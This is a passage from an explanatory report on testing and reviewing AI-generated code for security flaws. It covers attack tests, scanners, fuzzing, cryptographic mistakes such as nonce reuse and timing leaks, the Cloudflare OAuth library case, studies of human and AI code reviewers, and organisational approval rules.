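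An importer that does nothing would pass this attack test, so a team needs the functional test as well. The team should also confirm that the attack test fails on the vulnerable code and passes on the repaired code, as Wu and colleagues did for their benchmark. Otherwise, the test might pass only because it uploads the archive to the wrong address.

Passing a test rules out only the attacks that the test tried, as *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* points out. For example, a developer might repair the importer by checking that each full path begins with /data/imports. The importer now passes the test above, but a file named ../imports-private/keys.txt goes to /data/imports-private/keys.txt, which also begins with /data/imports. The attacker can still write to a neighbouring folder.

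### Why permission rules are harder to check

Nearly every program that unpacks archives should write files only inside the destination folder, so a scanner's makers can write that rule once. Scanners often enforce such rules with taint analysis. As *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) explains, the scanner follows untrusted data from where it enters the program to a dangerous operation, and warns if nothing along the way makes the data safe. In the importer, the untrusted data is the file name and the dangerous operation is writing to disk.

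Taint analysis can't detect the flaw in the web page that returns any invoice to anyone. The page may look up the invoice with a safe database command and lack only a permission check. *SPLASH* (2026) notes that scanners are good at flagging dangerous code, but that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. A scanner could warn about every page that returns a record without checking permissions, but it would then also flag every public product listing.

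An attack test can find the missing rule if someone specifies who should be refused access. An application with four kinds of user and 50 pages has 200 combinations, and only its owner can decide which to allow. Once the owner has listed them, a program could log in as each kind of user and try every page within minutes. These checks would still miss the invoice flaw, because all customers may open the invoice page. The test also has to request one customer's invoice while logged in as another.

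Scanners also miss many of the flaws they are built to find. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* cites an earlier study in which six scanners for C code missed between 47% and 80% of 192 known vulnerabilities in 27 real programs. A team that assumes its scanner catches 90% of flaws would therefore badly underestimate the remaining risk.

### Arithmetic that wraps round

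A C program usually reserves memory for a list of numbers before storing it. A list of n four-byte numbers needs 4 × n bytes, but if the program holds that product in 32 bits, the product wraps round to zero when n reaches 2^30. With n = 2^30 + 1, the true product is 2^32 + 4, which wraps to 4. The program then reserves room for only one number but writes every number the attacker sends, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Tests with ten or ten thousand numbers would still pass.

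In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) looked for flaws like this in 3,500 programs that seven models had written for 500 security-related tasks. Their tool, COBALT, first searches for suspicious code, such as a memory request that multiplies two numbers without checking their size. It then uses Z3, a solver that determines whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. In this example, Z3 checks whether any 32-bit n makes 4 × n smaller than n. No positive number does so in ordinary arithmetic, so any solution must be a case of wrapping. Z3 finds one by reasoning about the bits, without trying all 4.3 billion values. If the program first rejected large values of n, and COBALT included that check in the conditions, there would be no solution.

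COBALT reported a flaw in 55.8% of the programs. The rate was highest for integer arithmetic (87%) and memory allocation (67%), and lowest for cryptography (25%). Z3 confirmed 1,055 findings. Blain and Noiseux also built attacks for seven findings. Six worked, including an SQL injection that extracted every record from a test database. The seventh, a zip slip, failed only because Python 3.12 blocked it.

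Blain and Noiseux overstate what Z3 establishes when they call the findings it confirmed "formally proven exploitable". In the example above, Z3 proves that the multiplication can wrap in 32 bits, but not that an attacker can get such a large n into the program. On most current computers, C would calculate this product in 64 bits, where 2^32 + 4 fits. The program would then try to allocate four gigabytes of memory, which might crash it but wouldn't let the attacker overwrite anything.

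They also ran six scanners on a smaller set of 250 programs, of which 90 contained a flaw that Z3 had confirmed.

| Scanner | Programs it checked | Programs it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | All 250 | 16 |
| Bandit | 163 in Python | 5 |
| FlawFinder | 87 in C | 4 |
| Cppcheck | 87 in C | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 87 in C | 0 |
| CodeQL | The 90 with confirmed flaws | 0 |

Together, the scanners flagged only two of the 90 programs, because those two also used a risky function for joining text. No scanner detected an overflow in a memory calculation.

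This comparison favours COBALT, which comes from a company Blain and Noiseux founded. It counts the flaws COBALT found and the others missed, but not the flaws COBALT missed. Scanner makers may have chosen not to warn about every unchecked multiplication, because most are harmless and developers would soon ignore the warnings. Still, a clean result from these six scanners is poor evidence that a C program calculates its memory needs safely.

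The models themselves did much better as reviewers. Blain and Noiseux asked each of the five models that had written the smaller set to look for vulnerabilities in its own flawed programs. The models identified 70 of the 89 programs as vulnerable (one request timed out). Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o identified 12 of 18. By contrast, telling these models to write secure code had reduced the share of programs that COBALT flagged only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

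A model can therefore often spot its own mistakes, at least when asked to look. But every program in this test was vulnerable, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89. Without any sound programs, the test could not measure how often the models raise false alarms. All five models are also fairly old now.

### Finding crashes by fuzzing

Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, can find overflows like these. Most fuzzers start with a few valid inputs and change them at random. Developers usually compile the program with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops it as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. Without the checker, a small overflow might have no visible effect, and the fuzzer would miss it.

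Suppose the program above uses 32-bit arithmetic to calculate how much memory it needs, reads n from the first four bytes of a file, and then reads 1,000 numbers from the rest. If a fuzzer picks n at random, the program reserves too little memory for those 1,000 numbers about once in 1.07 million tries. At 5,000 tries a second, the fuzzer would find the overflow in about three and a half minutes on average.

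Random changes alone would work badly if the file had to begin with a particular four-byte marker, because a random guess would be right only once in 4.3 billion tries. So fuzzers commonly record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that get further. If the program checks the marker one byte at a time, the fuzzer needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all.

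An input can reach a faulty line without triggering the fault. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line that automated tests had run five million times. Fuzzing also detects a flaw only if it causes a visible symptom, such as a crash. A server that returns someone else's invoice doesn't crash, so a fuzzer could trigger that flaw repeatedly without reporting it.

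### A number that must never repeat

Programs usually protect stored or transmitted data with authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the recipient detect tampering. It needs a secret key and a nonce, short for "number used once". The nonce doesn't have to be secret, and programs normally send it with the message, but it must never repeat under the same key.

The two algorithms most often used for this, AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, turn the key and nonce into random-looking bytes called the keystream. They combine the keystream with the message using xor, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Applying xor to the encrypted message with the same keystream restores the original.

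The table shows one byte from each of two messages, in hexadecimal, encrypted with the same key and nonce.

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Original byte | 41 (the letter A) | 42 (the letter B) |
| Keystream byte | 9C | 9C |
| Encrypted byte | DD | DE |

An attacker who intercepts both encrypted bytes can calculate DD xor DE = 03, which equals 41 xor 42 because the keystream cancels out. If the attacker knows or guesses that the first letter was A, they can calculate 03 xor 41 = 42 and learn that the second was B. The same applies to every byte, so anyone who knows all of one message can read the other up to the same length. With AES-GCM, a repeated nonce can also let an attacker forge messages.

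The usual test encrypts a message, decrypts it, and checks that the result matches the original. Here DD xor 9C gives 41 and DE xor 9C gives 42, so the test passes. It would pass for every message, even though the attacker can read the messages.

A better test encrypts the same message twice and checks that the results differ. This catches a program that always uses the same nonce, but not one whose nonces count up from 1 each time it starts. To catch that, the test has to restart the program between encryptions and keep the same key. A compiler can check that the nonce has the right length, but not whether the program has used it before.

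### How often models misuse cryptography

*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested three older models on these two algorithms. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder wrote 240 Rust programs, but only 56 (23.3%) compiled. The most common problem was calling library functions that don't exist. A coding agent would have seen the compiler's errors and tried again, so the low compilation rate is little guide to how agents would perform.

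Elsayed and colleagues also wrote a scanner for mistakes in Rust encryption code, and it flagged 32 of the 56 programs (57%). All 32 stop abruptly if encryption or decryption fails, a fairly minor flaw that might let someone crash a server by sending it a damaged message. Only two programs had a critical flaw. One had its key written into the code, and the other encrypted two messages with the same nonce. The model had been asked to explain how to generate nonces securely before it wrote the second program.

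CodeQL, a scanner from GitHub, found no real flaws in the 56 programs. It raised two alerts, both false, about a program that filled a nonce with zeros and immediately overwrote them with random bytes. CodeQL apparently treated the zeros as the final nonce. But the programs had only two critical flaws, so missing both is weak evidence of how often CodeQL misses such flaws.

The study's 240 programs also provide less evidence than 240 independent samples would. Elsayed and colleagues generated ten programs from each of only 24 combinations of model, algorithm and prompt. They set the models to choose the most likely continuation at nearly every step, so the ten programs from each combination were probably very similar. Some combinations produced no program that compiled.

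Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, ran a much larger test with a newer model. They had GPT-5.5 and the older Llama 3.3 write Java programs for 12 kinds of security task, using prompts that didn't mention security requirements. Among the programs that compiled and used the right component, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's misused it in a known insecure way, compared with 58.5% of Llama's. An earlier study by Mousavi and others had found misuse in about 70% of ChatGPT's programs for the same tasks, so models seem to have improved. GPT-5.5 got its result with reasoning switched off and only one attempt at each program.

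GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes with digital signatures, public-key encryption or random numbers, but it often failed when turning a password into a key, storing keys or opening a secure connection. Lu and colleagues suggest that these tasks involve several security decisions that the instructions leave out. To turn a password into a key, for example, a program scrambles it many times to slow down anyone guessing passwords. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 rounds as an example of an insecure choice and 100,000 as a secure one. Both produce a working key, so functional tests pass, but 100 rounds let an attacker guess about 1,000 times as fast. A scanner can easily catch this mistake if the number appears in the code.

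Adding a general instruction to write secure code cut GPT-5.5's misuse rate from 36.6% to 17.7%. Automatically adding relevant documentation, examples or warnings reduced it to between 5.6% and 14.2%, depending on how the researchers searched for this material. When they supplied only descriptions of known mistakes, none of the 1,016 valid programs contained one. But the researchers checked for the same mistakes they had described, so the result doesn't show that the model would avoid others.

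Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, report even higher rates of insecure code, from 56.0% for a small Qwen model to 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave seven models 150 Python tasks, each in three versions. One version encouraged an insecure shortcut, one didn't mention security, and one spelled out good practice. Spelling out good practice made little difference, since 71.7% of the resulting programs had flaws, compared with 74.2% when the task didn't mention security.

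Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each program was secure. It was about 86% accurate on the 210 programs the researchers checked by hand, so some of the flaws it reported weren't real. Larger models may also have scored worse because they wrote longer programs, which gave GPT-4o more code to find flaws in. GPT-4o only read the code, so it couldn't measure how long a program takes to handle different secrets.

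### Timing leaks

Authenticated encryption can also fail through a timing leak, like the one in the earlier routine that stops comparing at the first wrong character. Each message carries a tag, often 16 bytes long, that lets the recipient check whether anyone has altered it. An attacker who wants a server to accept a forged message faces 2^128 possible 16-byte tags, far too many to try.

But if the server compares tags in the same way, the attacker can use the delays to find the correct tag one byte at a time. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, though the attacker may have to repeat each one many times to average out other delays.

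A safe comparison always examines all 16 bytes. It XORs each pair of bytes, which gives zero only if they match, then combines the results and checks once at the end whether they are all zero. Both the safe and unsafe versions pass functional tests, but a scanner can catch the simplest unsafe cases by searching for ordinary comparisons of secret values.

Compilers rearrange code to make it faster, which can introduce a timing leak even when the source code is correct. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a routine that reads a secret position in a table. The programmer writes it to go through the same steps whatever the position, but the compiler may add a shortcut that depends on the secret. Researchers who tested 19 cryptographic libraries with five compilers found compiler-introduced leaks in many of them. Trail of Bits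 has built an instruction that tells the compiler not to alter such code, but developers have to know where to use it.

Specialised tools can find timing leaks. *ZeroLeak* (2023) had GPT-4 write the AES encryption algorithm in C and tested the code with Microwalk, a tool that detects when a program's behaviour depends on a secret. GPT-4 had used a well-known fast design that looks up values in tables, at positions determined partly by the key. Reading some parts of a table can take longer than others, so the timing reveals something about the key. Microwalk found 11 leaking lines in the encryption functions, and GPT-4 repaired all of them when given their locations.

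Experts also leave timing leaks in code they write by hand. Brumley (2026) presented one in both OpenSSL and BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL. It occurs when the program loads a private key, before any encryption begins, so a team that measured only the encryption routines would have missed it.

### How cryptographers test their own code

Cryptographers test their code with published inputs and correct answers, known as test vectors. Filippo Valsorda, who helps maintain the cryptographic code of the programming language Go, was implementing a new signature algorithm by hand when he tested it with these vectors and found that his code rejected every valid signature. In *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography*, he describes how Claude found the cause within minutes. He then gave it two earlier bugs he had already fixed, and it found those too. He discarded Claude's fix and wrote his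 own, so he didn't have to trust code the model had written.

Ordinary test vectors catch many errors quickly but rarely include the unusual inputs an attacker would choose. Project Wycheproof collects inputs designed to trigger known attacks and mistakes. Trail of Bits used it to test elliptic, a JavaScript library with more than 10 million downloads a week, and found five vulnerabilities (*We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof*, 2025).

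In one of them, the library failed to check that a number in a signature was below a fixed limit, n. Adding n to the number doesn't affect the result, because the algorithm ignores multiples of n. If n were 13 and a valid signature contained 5, an attacker could replace it with 18 and get a second signature that the library also accepted. The attacker can't sign a new message this way, but software that uses elliptic would accept a signature that other software correctly rejects, which could cause trouble in a system where all participants have to agree.

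Another flaw made the library reject valid signatures when a message's hash (a number calculated from its contents) began with 32 zero bits. Only about one message in 4.3 billion has such a hash, so random testing would almost never reveal the flaw. Wycheproof includes such a message, but its maintainers describe Wycheproof as "by no means complete".

Testers can compare programs that should behave identically instead of working out the correct result for each input. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) describes a system that used GPT-5-nano to help generate 30,000 malformed signatures. The system ran them through 48 cryptographic libraries and a formally verified reference program, and looked for signatures that a library accepted but the reference rejected. This method suits cryptography better than ordinary web applications, which rarely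 have a second version to compare against.

Formally verified code still needs these checks. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) reports five problems in libcrux, a library its makers market as formally verified.

AI tools can now find some cryptographic flaws that leave all the usual outputs correct. *AI meets Cryptography 1* describes seven confirmed bugs that zkSecurity, a security company, found by using such tools on CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. One bug was in a scheme that lets people decrypt a message only if they meet certain conditions, such as working in finance and being in the United States. To require both conditions, the program should split a secret number into two shares that are useless separately. For example, it might split 42 into a random number, 17, and the remainder, 25. CIRCL's code split it into 42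 and 0, so one share gave away the whole secret.

The shares still added up to 42, so everyone entitled to read a message could decrypt it, and tests using only their keys would pass. But the mistake let every key holder read every message. An attack test that tried to decrypt a message with the wrong person's key would have exposed this, just as testing with a second customer account exposes the invoice flaw.

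zkSecurity's staff still had to confirm each bug, and the AI judged severity poorly, rating four of the seven bugs higher than Cloudflare did and one lower. zkSecurity has scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and has over a thousand possible flaws, which its experts must check before reporting them. Repairs can lag even further behind. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had told open-source projects about 5,087 vulnerabilities found with its models, and knew of patches for only 629.

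## What code review catches

When no tool can detect a missing rule, teams depend on a reviewer to notice it. OWASP calls security review "probably the single-most effective technique" for finding security bugs early, according to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022). But experiments from before AI coding tools suggest that a single reviewer misses a lot.

### Human reviewers before AI

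In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in a small web application. None found all the known flaws, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably better. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* cites the study's conclusion that several people may have to inspect the same code to find a vulnerability, which can make manual review too expensive to be practical.

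Suppose each reviewer has a one in three chance of finding a particular vulnerability, and they search independently. One reviewer misses it 67% of the time, and three reviewers all miss it 30% of the time. It takes eight reviewers to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Few teams could spare eight people for one change, and even eight might not be enough, because reviewers tend to struggle with the same flaws.

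Some reviewers miss flaws that they know how to recognise. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which many developers who had overlooked a vulnerability found it once the researchers told them there was one. Ordinary reviewers get no such warning. They usually check whether the change does its job, and most changes contain nothing an attacker could use.

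### A login library that experts reviewed line by line

In early 2025 Kenton Varda, lead engineer of Cloudflare Workers, used Claude to write most of an OAuth library. Developers can build the library into their services to control which apps may use a customer's account, so a flaw in it could affect many services at once.

Varda was sceptical at first and expected to laugh at the code. He wrote in the project's README that security experts had reviewed every line and compared it with the relevant standards, so the result was not "vibe coded" (quoted by gregorywegory on the forum Hacker News). In a thread with srhtftw, he counted about five days of heavy work on the library. Willison (2025) quotes his estimate that building it by hand would have taken weeks or months. Varda also called the project a "pretty ideal use case", because the standard and the platform were both well known.

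At the end of April 2025, Cloudflare disclosed that the library lacked one of the best-known checks in OAuth. The check belongs to the first of these steps:

1. Alice clicks "connect" in a calendar app, which sends her browser to the login server. The link names the app and gives the address where the server should send her afterwards.
2. Alice logs in and approves the app.
3. The server sends her browser to the address in the link, with a one-time code attached.
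4. The app exchanges the code for a token that gives it access to her account.

Anyone can write a link like the one in step 1, so the server has to confirm that the app has registered the address in the link. Without that check, an attacker can write a link that names the calendar app but gives the attacker's own address, and the server will send Alice's code there.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), the public record of the flaw, the attack also required Alice to have approved the app before and the attacker to trick her into visiting a malicious website. The service built on the library had to approve returning apps automatically, as many do. The attacker could then potentially steal her credentials for that service and impersonate her. Cloudflare rated the flaw as medium severity and, according to OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), fixed it in version 0.0.5.

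The library did check the address in step 4, but by then the attacker already had the code. According to the record, the missing check was much more important than this one, and leaving it out was a basic mistake that the OAuth standard covers at length. By the same account, the library's author knew about the requirement and thought about it a lot during the design, but forgot to make sure the code included it.

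Reading every line is a poor way to find this kind of flaw, because no line is wrong. A reviewer who checks each line against the standard can miss a requirement that no code enforces. Starting from the standard and looking for the code that enforces each requirement is more likely to work, though the check in step 4 might have led a reviewer to believe that the library handled redirect addresses properly.

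Cloudflare disclosed a second flaw in the library on the same day. An attacker could make the library skip PKCE, which checks that the program exchanging the authorization code is the one that started the login. stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider* gives this flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10, although PKCE is only a second layer of defence. The site listed no new vulnerabilities in the library for the first half of 2026. This could be because the code is now sound or because few people have looked for flaws.

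### Neil Madden's independent review

In June 2025, after Cloudflare had fixed both flaws, Neil Madden reviewed the library in *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library*. Madden wrote a book on API security and was once the security architect for a leading OAuth provider. He looked at the code only briefly, partly during meetings, and was fairly impressed at first by how well Claude had structured it.

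The project's history recorded the prompts, so Madden could also see what Cloudflare's engineer had caught. The library had to encrypt some data so that only someone with a valid token could read it. Claude made the encryption key by hashing the token, but the library already used the same hash as the token's ID and stored it next to the encrypted data. Anyone who obtained the database would also have had the keys. Encryption and decryption would still have worked, so a functional test would have passed.

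The engineer spotted the problem and explained it to Claude, which switched to a deliberately slow method meant for passwords. The engineer rejected that too, because tokens are already too random to guess, and specified a fast method using a fixed number. Madden thought someone less experienced with cryptographic code would probably have missed the original flaw.

He also found mistakes that remained. The most telling was in the token generator, which produced some characters slightly more often than others. This often happens when code picks one of 62 letters and digits by dividing a random byte by 62 and using the remainder. A byte has 256 possible values, and 256 = 4 × 62 + 8, so eight of the characters come up five times in 256 and the other 54 only four times. With this bias, even the likeliest 32-character token would have a probability of (5/256)^32, or about 1 in 2^182, and Madden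 didn't think anyone could exploit the bias in Cloudflare's tokens. But it is a well-known error that had apparently been there since the first commit, and he thought it suggested that experts either hadn't read every line or had trusted Claude too much.

Madden leaned towards the first explanation. On the first day, one developer made 21 commits directly to the main version of the code, with no sign of review. A later review could have happened without leaving a trace in the history, so the commits cast doubt on the README's claim but don't prove it false.

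The tests bothered Madden more. The OAuth standard marks its firm requirements with the words MUST and MUST NOT, and he considers a test for each requirement the bare minimum for a login system. The library's tests covered little beyond basic functions. A test confirming that the library refused an unregistered address would have caught the missing check, however tired or hurried the reviewers were.

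Experts can also disagree about what they find. Madden was happy with the fixed number the engineer had specified, because it doesn't need to be secret. Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* treats the same number as a critical flaw. Ory sells competing software, and Madden's reasoning seems right, but a team without a cryptographer would have struggled to tell who was right.

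This library shows that tests are still needed when a developer says experts have checked every line. It also shows that an expert reader can stop a serious flaw that ordinary tests would have missed. One library is weak evidence of how often either happens. It also doesn't show that Claude did worse than a person would have, because nobody wrote the same library by hand for comparison. Madden thought the result was probably no worse than much human code, though he knew many engineers who would have done better. His former employer, ForgeRock, had hundreds of security bugs in its own OAuth software despite expert review and hundreds of thousands of automated tests on every commit. He still preferred to write a login system himself, to be sure he had really thought about it.

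### Stated standards and observed decisions

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 61.1% of respondents said they required more evidence before approving an AI-authored pull request than a human-authored one. Another 27.6% said they required about the same, and 11.3% said they required less.

The survey also asked what reviewers would do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in the time available.

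| Response | Human-authored change | AI-authored change |
|---|---|---|
| Block it until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence first | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Respondents reported using about as many kinds of check on AI-written code as on human-written code (2.9 on average, against 3.0), but they chose different ones. For complicated logic, 52.6% would sometimes trust a human author's reasoning, while only 15.0% would trust AI output because its tests passed. More respondents would run or inspect the tests for AI code (65.0%, against 52.1% for human code), and more would rewrite some of the code themselves to check it (20.5%, against 11.1%).

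These are the standards people say they apply, and the survey's layout may have exaggerated the differences. Each question about human-authored code appeared first, with the AI version on the same page, which encourages people to give contrasting answers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) has the same limitation. It asked reviewers how willing they were to accept a revision without asking for an explanation if it had passed automated checks. For every type of change, more people rated the AI's revision below the human's than above it. The gap was widest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does (146 people against 21), and narrowest for added tests (81 against 39). Reviewers were already reluctant to accept high-risk changes from anyone, so the AI's ratings had less room to be lower.

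An experiment that measured decisions found no such penalty. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. Some saw the revision labelled as a person's work and others as an AI's. The code was simple or complex, and the revision was correct or incorrect. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether developers decided correctly. Complexity did have an effect, because reviewers of complex code accepted incorrect revisions more often.

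The experiment is better evidence about behaviour, because each person saw only one label and couldn't compare it with another. But it covered only the decision whether to accept a small suggestion, which takes one click. Rahman and colleagues' respondents were instead thinking of whole pull requests from people who might not understand what they were submitting.

Knowing where code came from may matter more when developers have to work on it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues gave 28 students buggy code from Copilot and told only some of them its origin. Those who knew did better at checking and repairing it. They also used search and navigation tools more often to trace the code (4.6 times versus 2.8), but with so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.078).

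Reviewing AI-written code more strictly in general may not improve security much. Of the 158 people who told Rahman and colleagues why AI-authored changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 9.5% mentioned security, safety or compliance. A reviewer can demand a lot of evidence that a profile page works without checking whether users can edit other people's profiles.

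### More code for the same reviewers

Singh and colleagues' result on complexity is worrying because agents give reviewers more to understand. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that teams that used AI heavily spent 91% longer reviewing each pull request. It also cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. Lines added rose 281% in the first month, but the increase faded after two months. About a quarter of the people who told Rahman and colleagues that AI-authored changes were harder to approve blamed the size or number of the changes.

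Extra code does the most damage if it also makes reviewers less careful. Suppose a hypothetical team reviews 100 changes a month, one in five has a vulnerability, and reviewers catch half of them. The team ships ten vulnerabilities. If the number of changes doubles, one in five is still vulnerable, and hurried reviewers catch only 30%, the team ships 28, nearly three times as many.

It is hard to establish whether people are reviewing less. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that in public GitHub projects, people merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for human pull requests, about 14%.

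The developer who had invoked the agent was the only reviewer of 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents' work gets more independent review than human work if these developers count as independent reviewers, but less if they count as authors checking their own work.

For security, it makes more sense to count developers who review their own agent's code as its authors. A developer who forgets to tell the agent about a permission rule may well forget to look for it in the code, much as Varda forgot to confirm a check he had thought about at length.

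Agarwal and colleagues also cite research by Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if more people now review agents' work but each becomes less careful with practice.

### Practices with evidence behind them

Asking reviewers to look for security flaws takes little effort, and there is experimental evidence that it helps. *Less is More* (2022) compared developers who reviewed code as usual with others who were asked to focus on security, some of whom also had a checklist. The request alone made developers much more likely to find the vulnerability. Adding a checklist did not clearly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the change. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* interprets the result as evidence that a reviewer's attitude matters.

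A checklist may still help with other reviews. This one was compared with a request that already had people looking for flaws, in a change small enough to review in one sitting. Checking code against a standard like OAuth is a different task, because the standard has far too many requirements to remember.

The evidence for splitting a large change into smaller ones is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) had 28 developers and graduate students review changes that were either combined or split into coherent parts. Reviewers of the split changes reported fewer false positives but didn't find more real defects. An experiment of that size could have missed a modest benefit, and the changes were far smaller than some that agents produce. Splitting can also hide a flaw that depends on how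 two of the parts interact.

Running code gives reviewers evidence they can't get from reading it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they took, and running the code rose from an average rank of 6.0 for human-authored changes to 4.9 for AI-authored ones. The benefit for security depends on what the reviewer tries. Clicking through a login page as an ordinary user would not have exposed the flaw in Cloudflare's library, but sending one request with an unregistered address would have.

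The evidence for naming an owner is mostly what reviewers say they want. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 33.9% of respondents said a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" would help them most before reviewing AI-authored code, compared with 16.3% for human-authored code. Only about 13% chose the name of a maintainer for either kind of code. The owner of Cloudflare's library knew the subject well and still missed the check, though he could explain afterwards exactly what had gone wrong.

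### How well AI reviewers work

A team short of reviewers can have another model read each change. Shen and colleagues tested how well this works on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark made from real bug reports. With the help of stronger tests, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models then reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

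| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 47% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium effort | 60% | 9% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium effort | 64% | 20% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

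At low effort, the models accepted between 65% and 78% of the wrong patches. Every model did better with more effort, but none caught more than 55% of the wrong patches in any of the nine settings.

Even a reviewer like this can be worth having. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six agent patches for Django that pass the original tests is wrong. If Opus at medium effort reviewed 100 such patches, it would reject about nine of the 17 wrong ones. About 9% of the patches it accepted would be wrong, compared with about 17% before review, and reviewing all 100 would cost less than $10.

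Opus would also reject about five of the 83 correct patches, so roughly one in three of its rejections would be a false alarm. For Haiku at medium effort, nearly three in four would be. If a developer paid $100 an hour took half an hour to investigate each false alarm, the five from Opus would cost about $240, far more than the reviews themselves, though that could still be well worth the money for a payment system.

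The figures for missed patches may be too pessimistic. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked, so the reviewers may have been right to accept some of them. But two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers to approve changes, so they had little incentive to make such reviewers look bad.

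A larger problem for anyone worried about attackers is that these were functional bugs. The models were told to reject a patch only if it failed a requirement or had a significant functional defect, and to treat security remarks as feedback. A model asked to look for vulnerabilities might do better or worse. Shen and colleagues cite a result in which a model judging deliberately deceptive security patches was right only 55.4% of the time on average.

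### Whether a second model adds independent evidence

Having the same model review a patch again seems to add very little. When Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews, it reached the same verdict every time, though with so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%.

Using a different model from the same company may not help much either. Shen and colleagues left three patches out of their sample because of an error in checking the labels. When they later tested these patches, all three models accepted all three at every effort setting, although two were wrong by the corrected labels. Each model had about a 50% chance of accepting a wrong patch at high effort, so if their mistakes were independent, all three would accept both wrong patches only about once in 64 tries. Two patches are too few to establish a pattern, and both may have been unusually hard,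 but a second opinion is most needed on hard patches.

Models may be especially unreliable when they review code they saw in training. Opus could often reproduce Django's official fix from the bug report alone, evidently because it had seen the fix in training. In reviews where that memory seemed to decide its verdict, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the others. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but those patches may also have been harder to judge. Models from different companies train on much of the same public code, so they could share this weakness.

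Blain and Noiseux's models often recognised vulnerabilities in their own programs when asked, so a reviewer doesn't have to be independent of the author to be useful. Independence matters when a team decides how far to trust an approval. Shen and colleagues cite research suggesting that checkers that run code and checkers that only read it have different strengths and work best together. A second model is therefore likely to add more if its job differs from the first's, such as writing and running an attack for each rule in the specification. A person can then examine any attack that succeeds, which takes much less judgement than deciding whether to believe a review.

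## Who approves generated code in organisations

A company can enforce rules that an open-source project can only ask strangers to follow. It knows who its developers are, and it can block changes that lack the right approval and look up who approved what. But it still has to decide which changes need approval and from whom, and busy or bored people may find ways round the rules.

### Turning a view about trust into rules

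A company that wants closer checks on sensitive code can start by classifying its repositories. An online shop might put login and payments in the top tier, the product catalogue in the middle and internal sales reports at the bottom, with stricter approval rules for each higher tier.

Naming code owners makes such rules automatic. On GitHub, a file in the repository lists folders and the people or teams responsible for them. A setting can then block any pull request that changes a listed folder until an owner approves it, so the shop could make its security team the owner of the login folder. But the rule applies according to where code is stored, so it can miss risky code in other folders. The profile-editing code in Bappy and colleagues' study, which let one user overwrite another's profile, would probably be in an ordinary folder that doesn't need the security team's approval. The file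 itself also needs an owner, because anyone who can edit it can remove a folder from the list.

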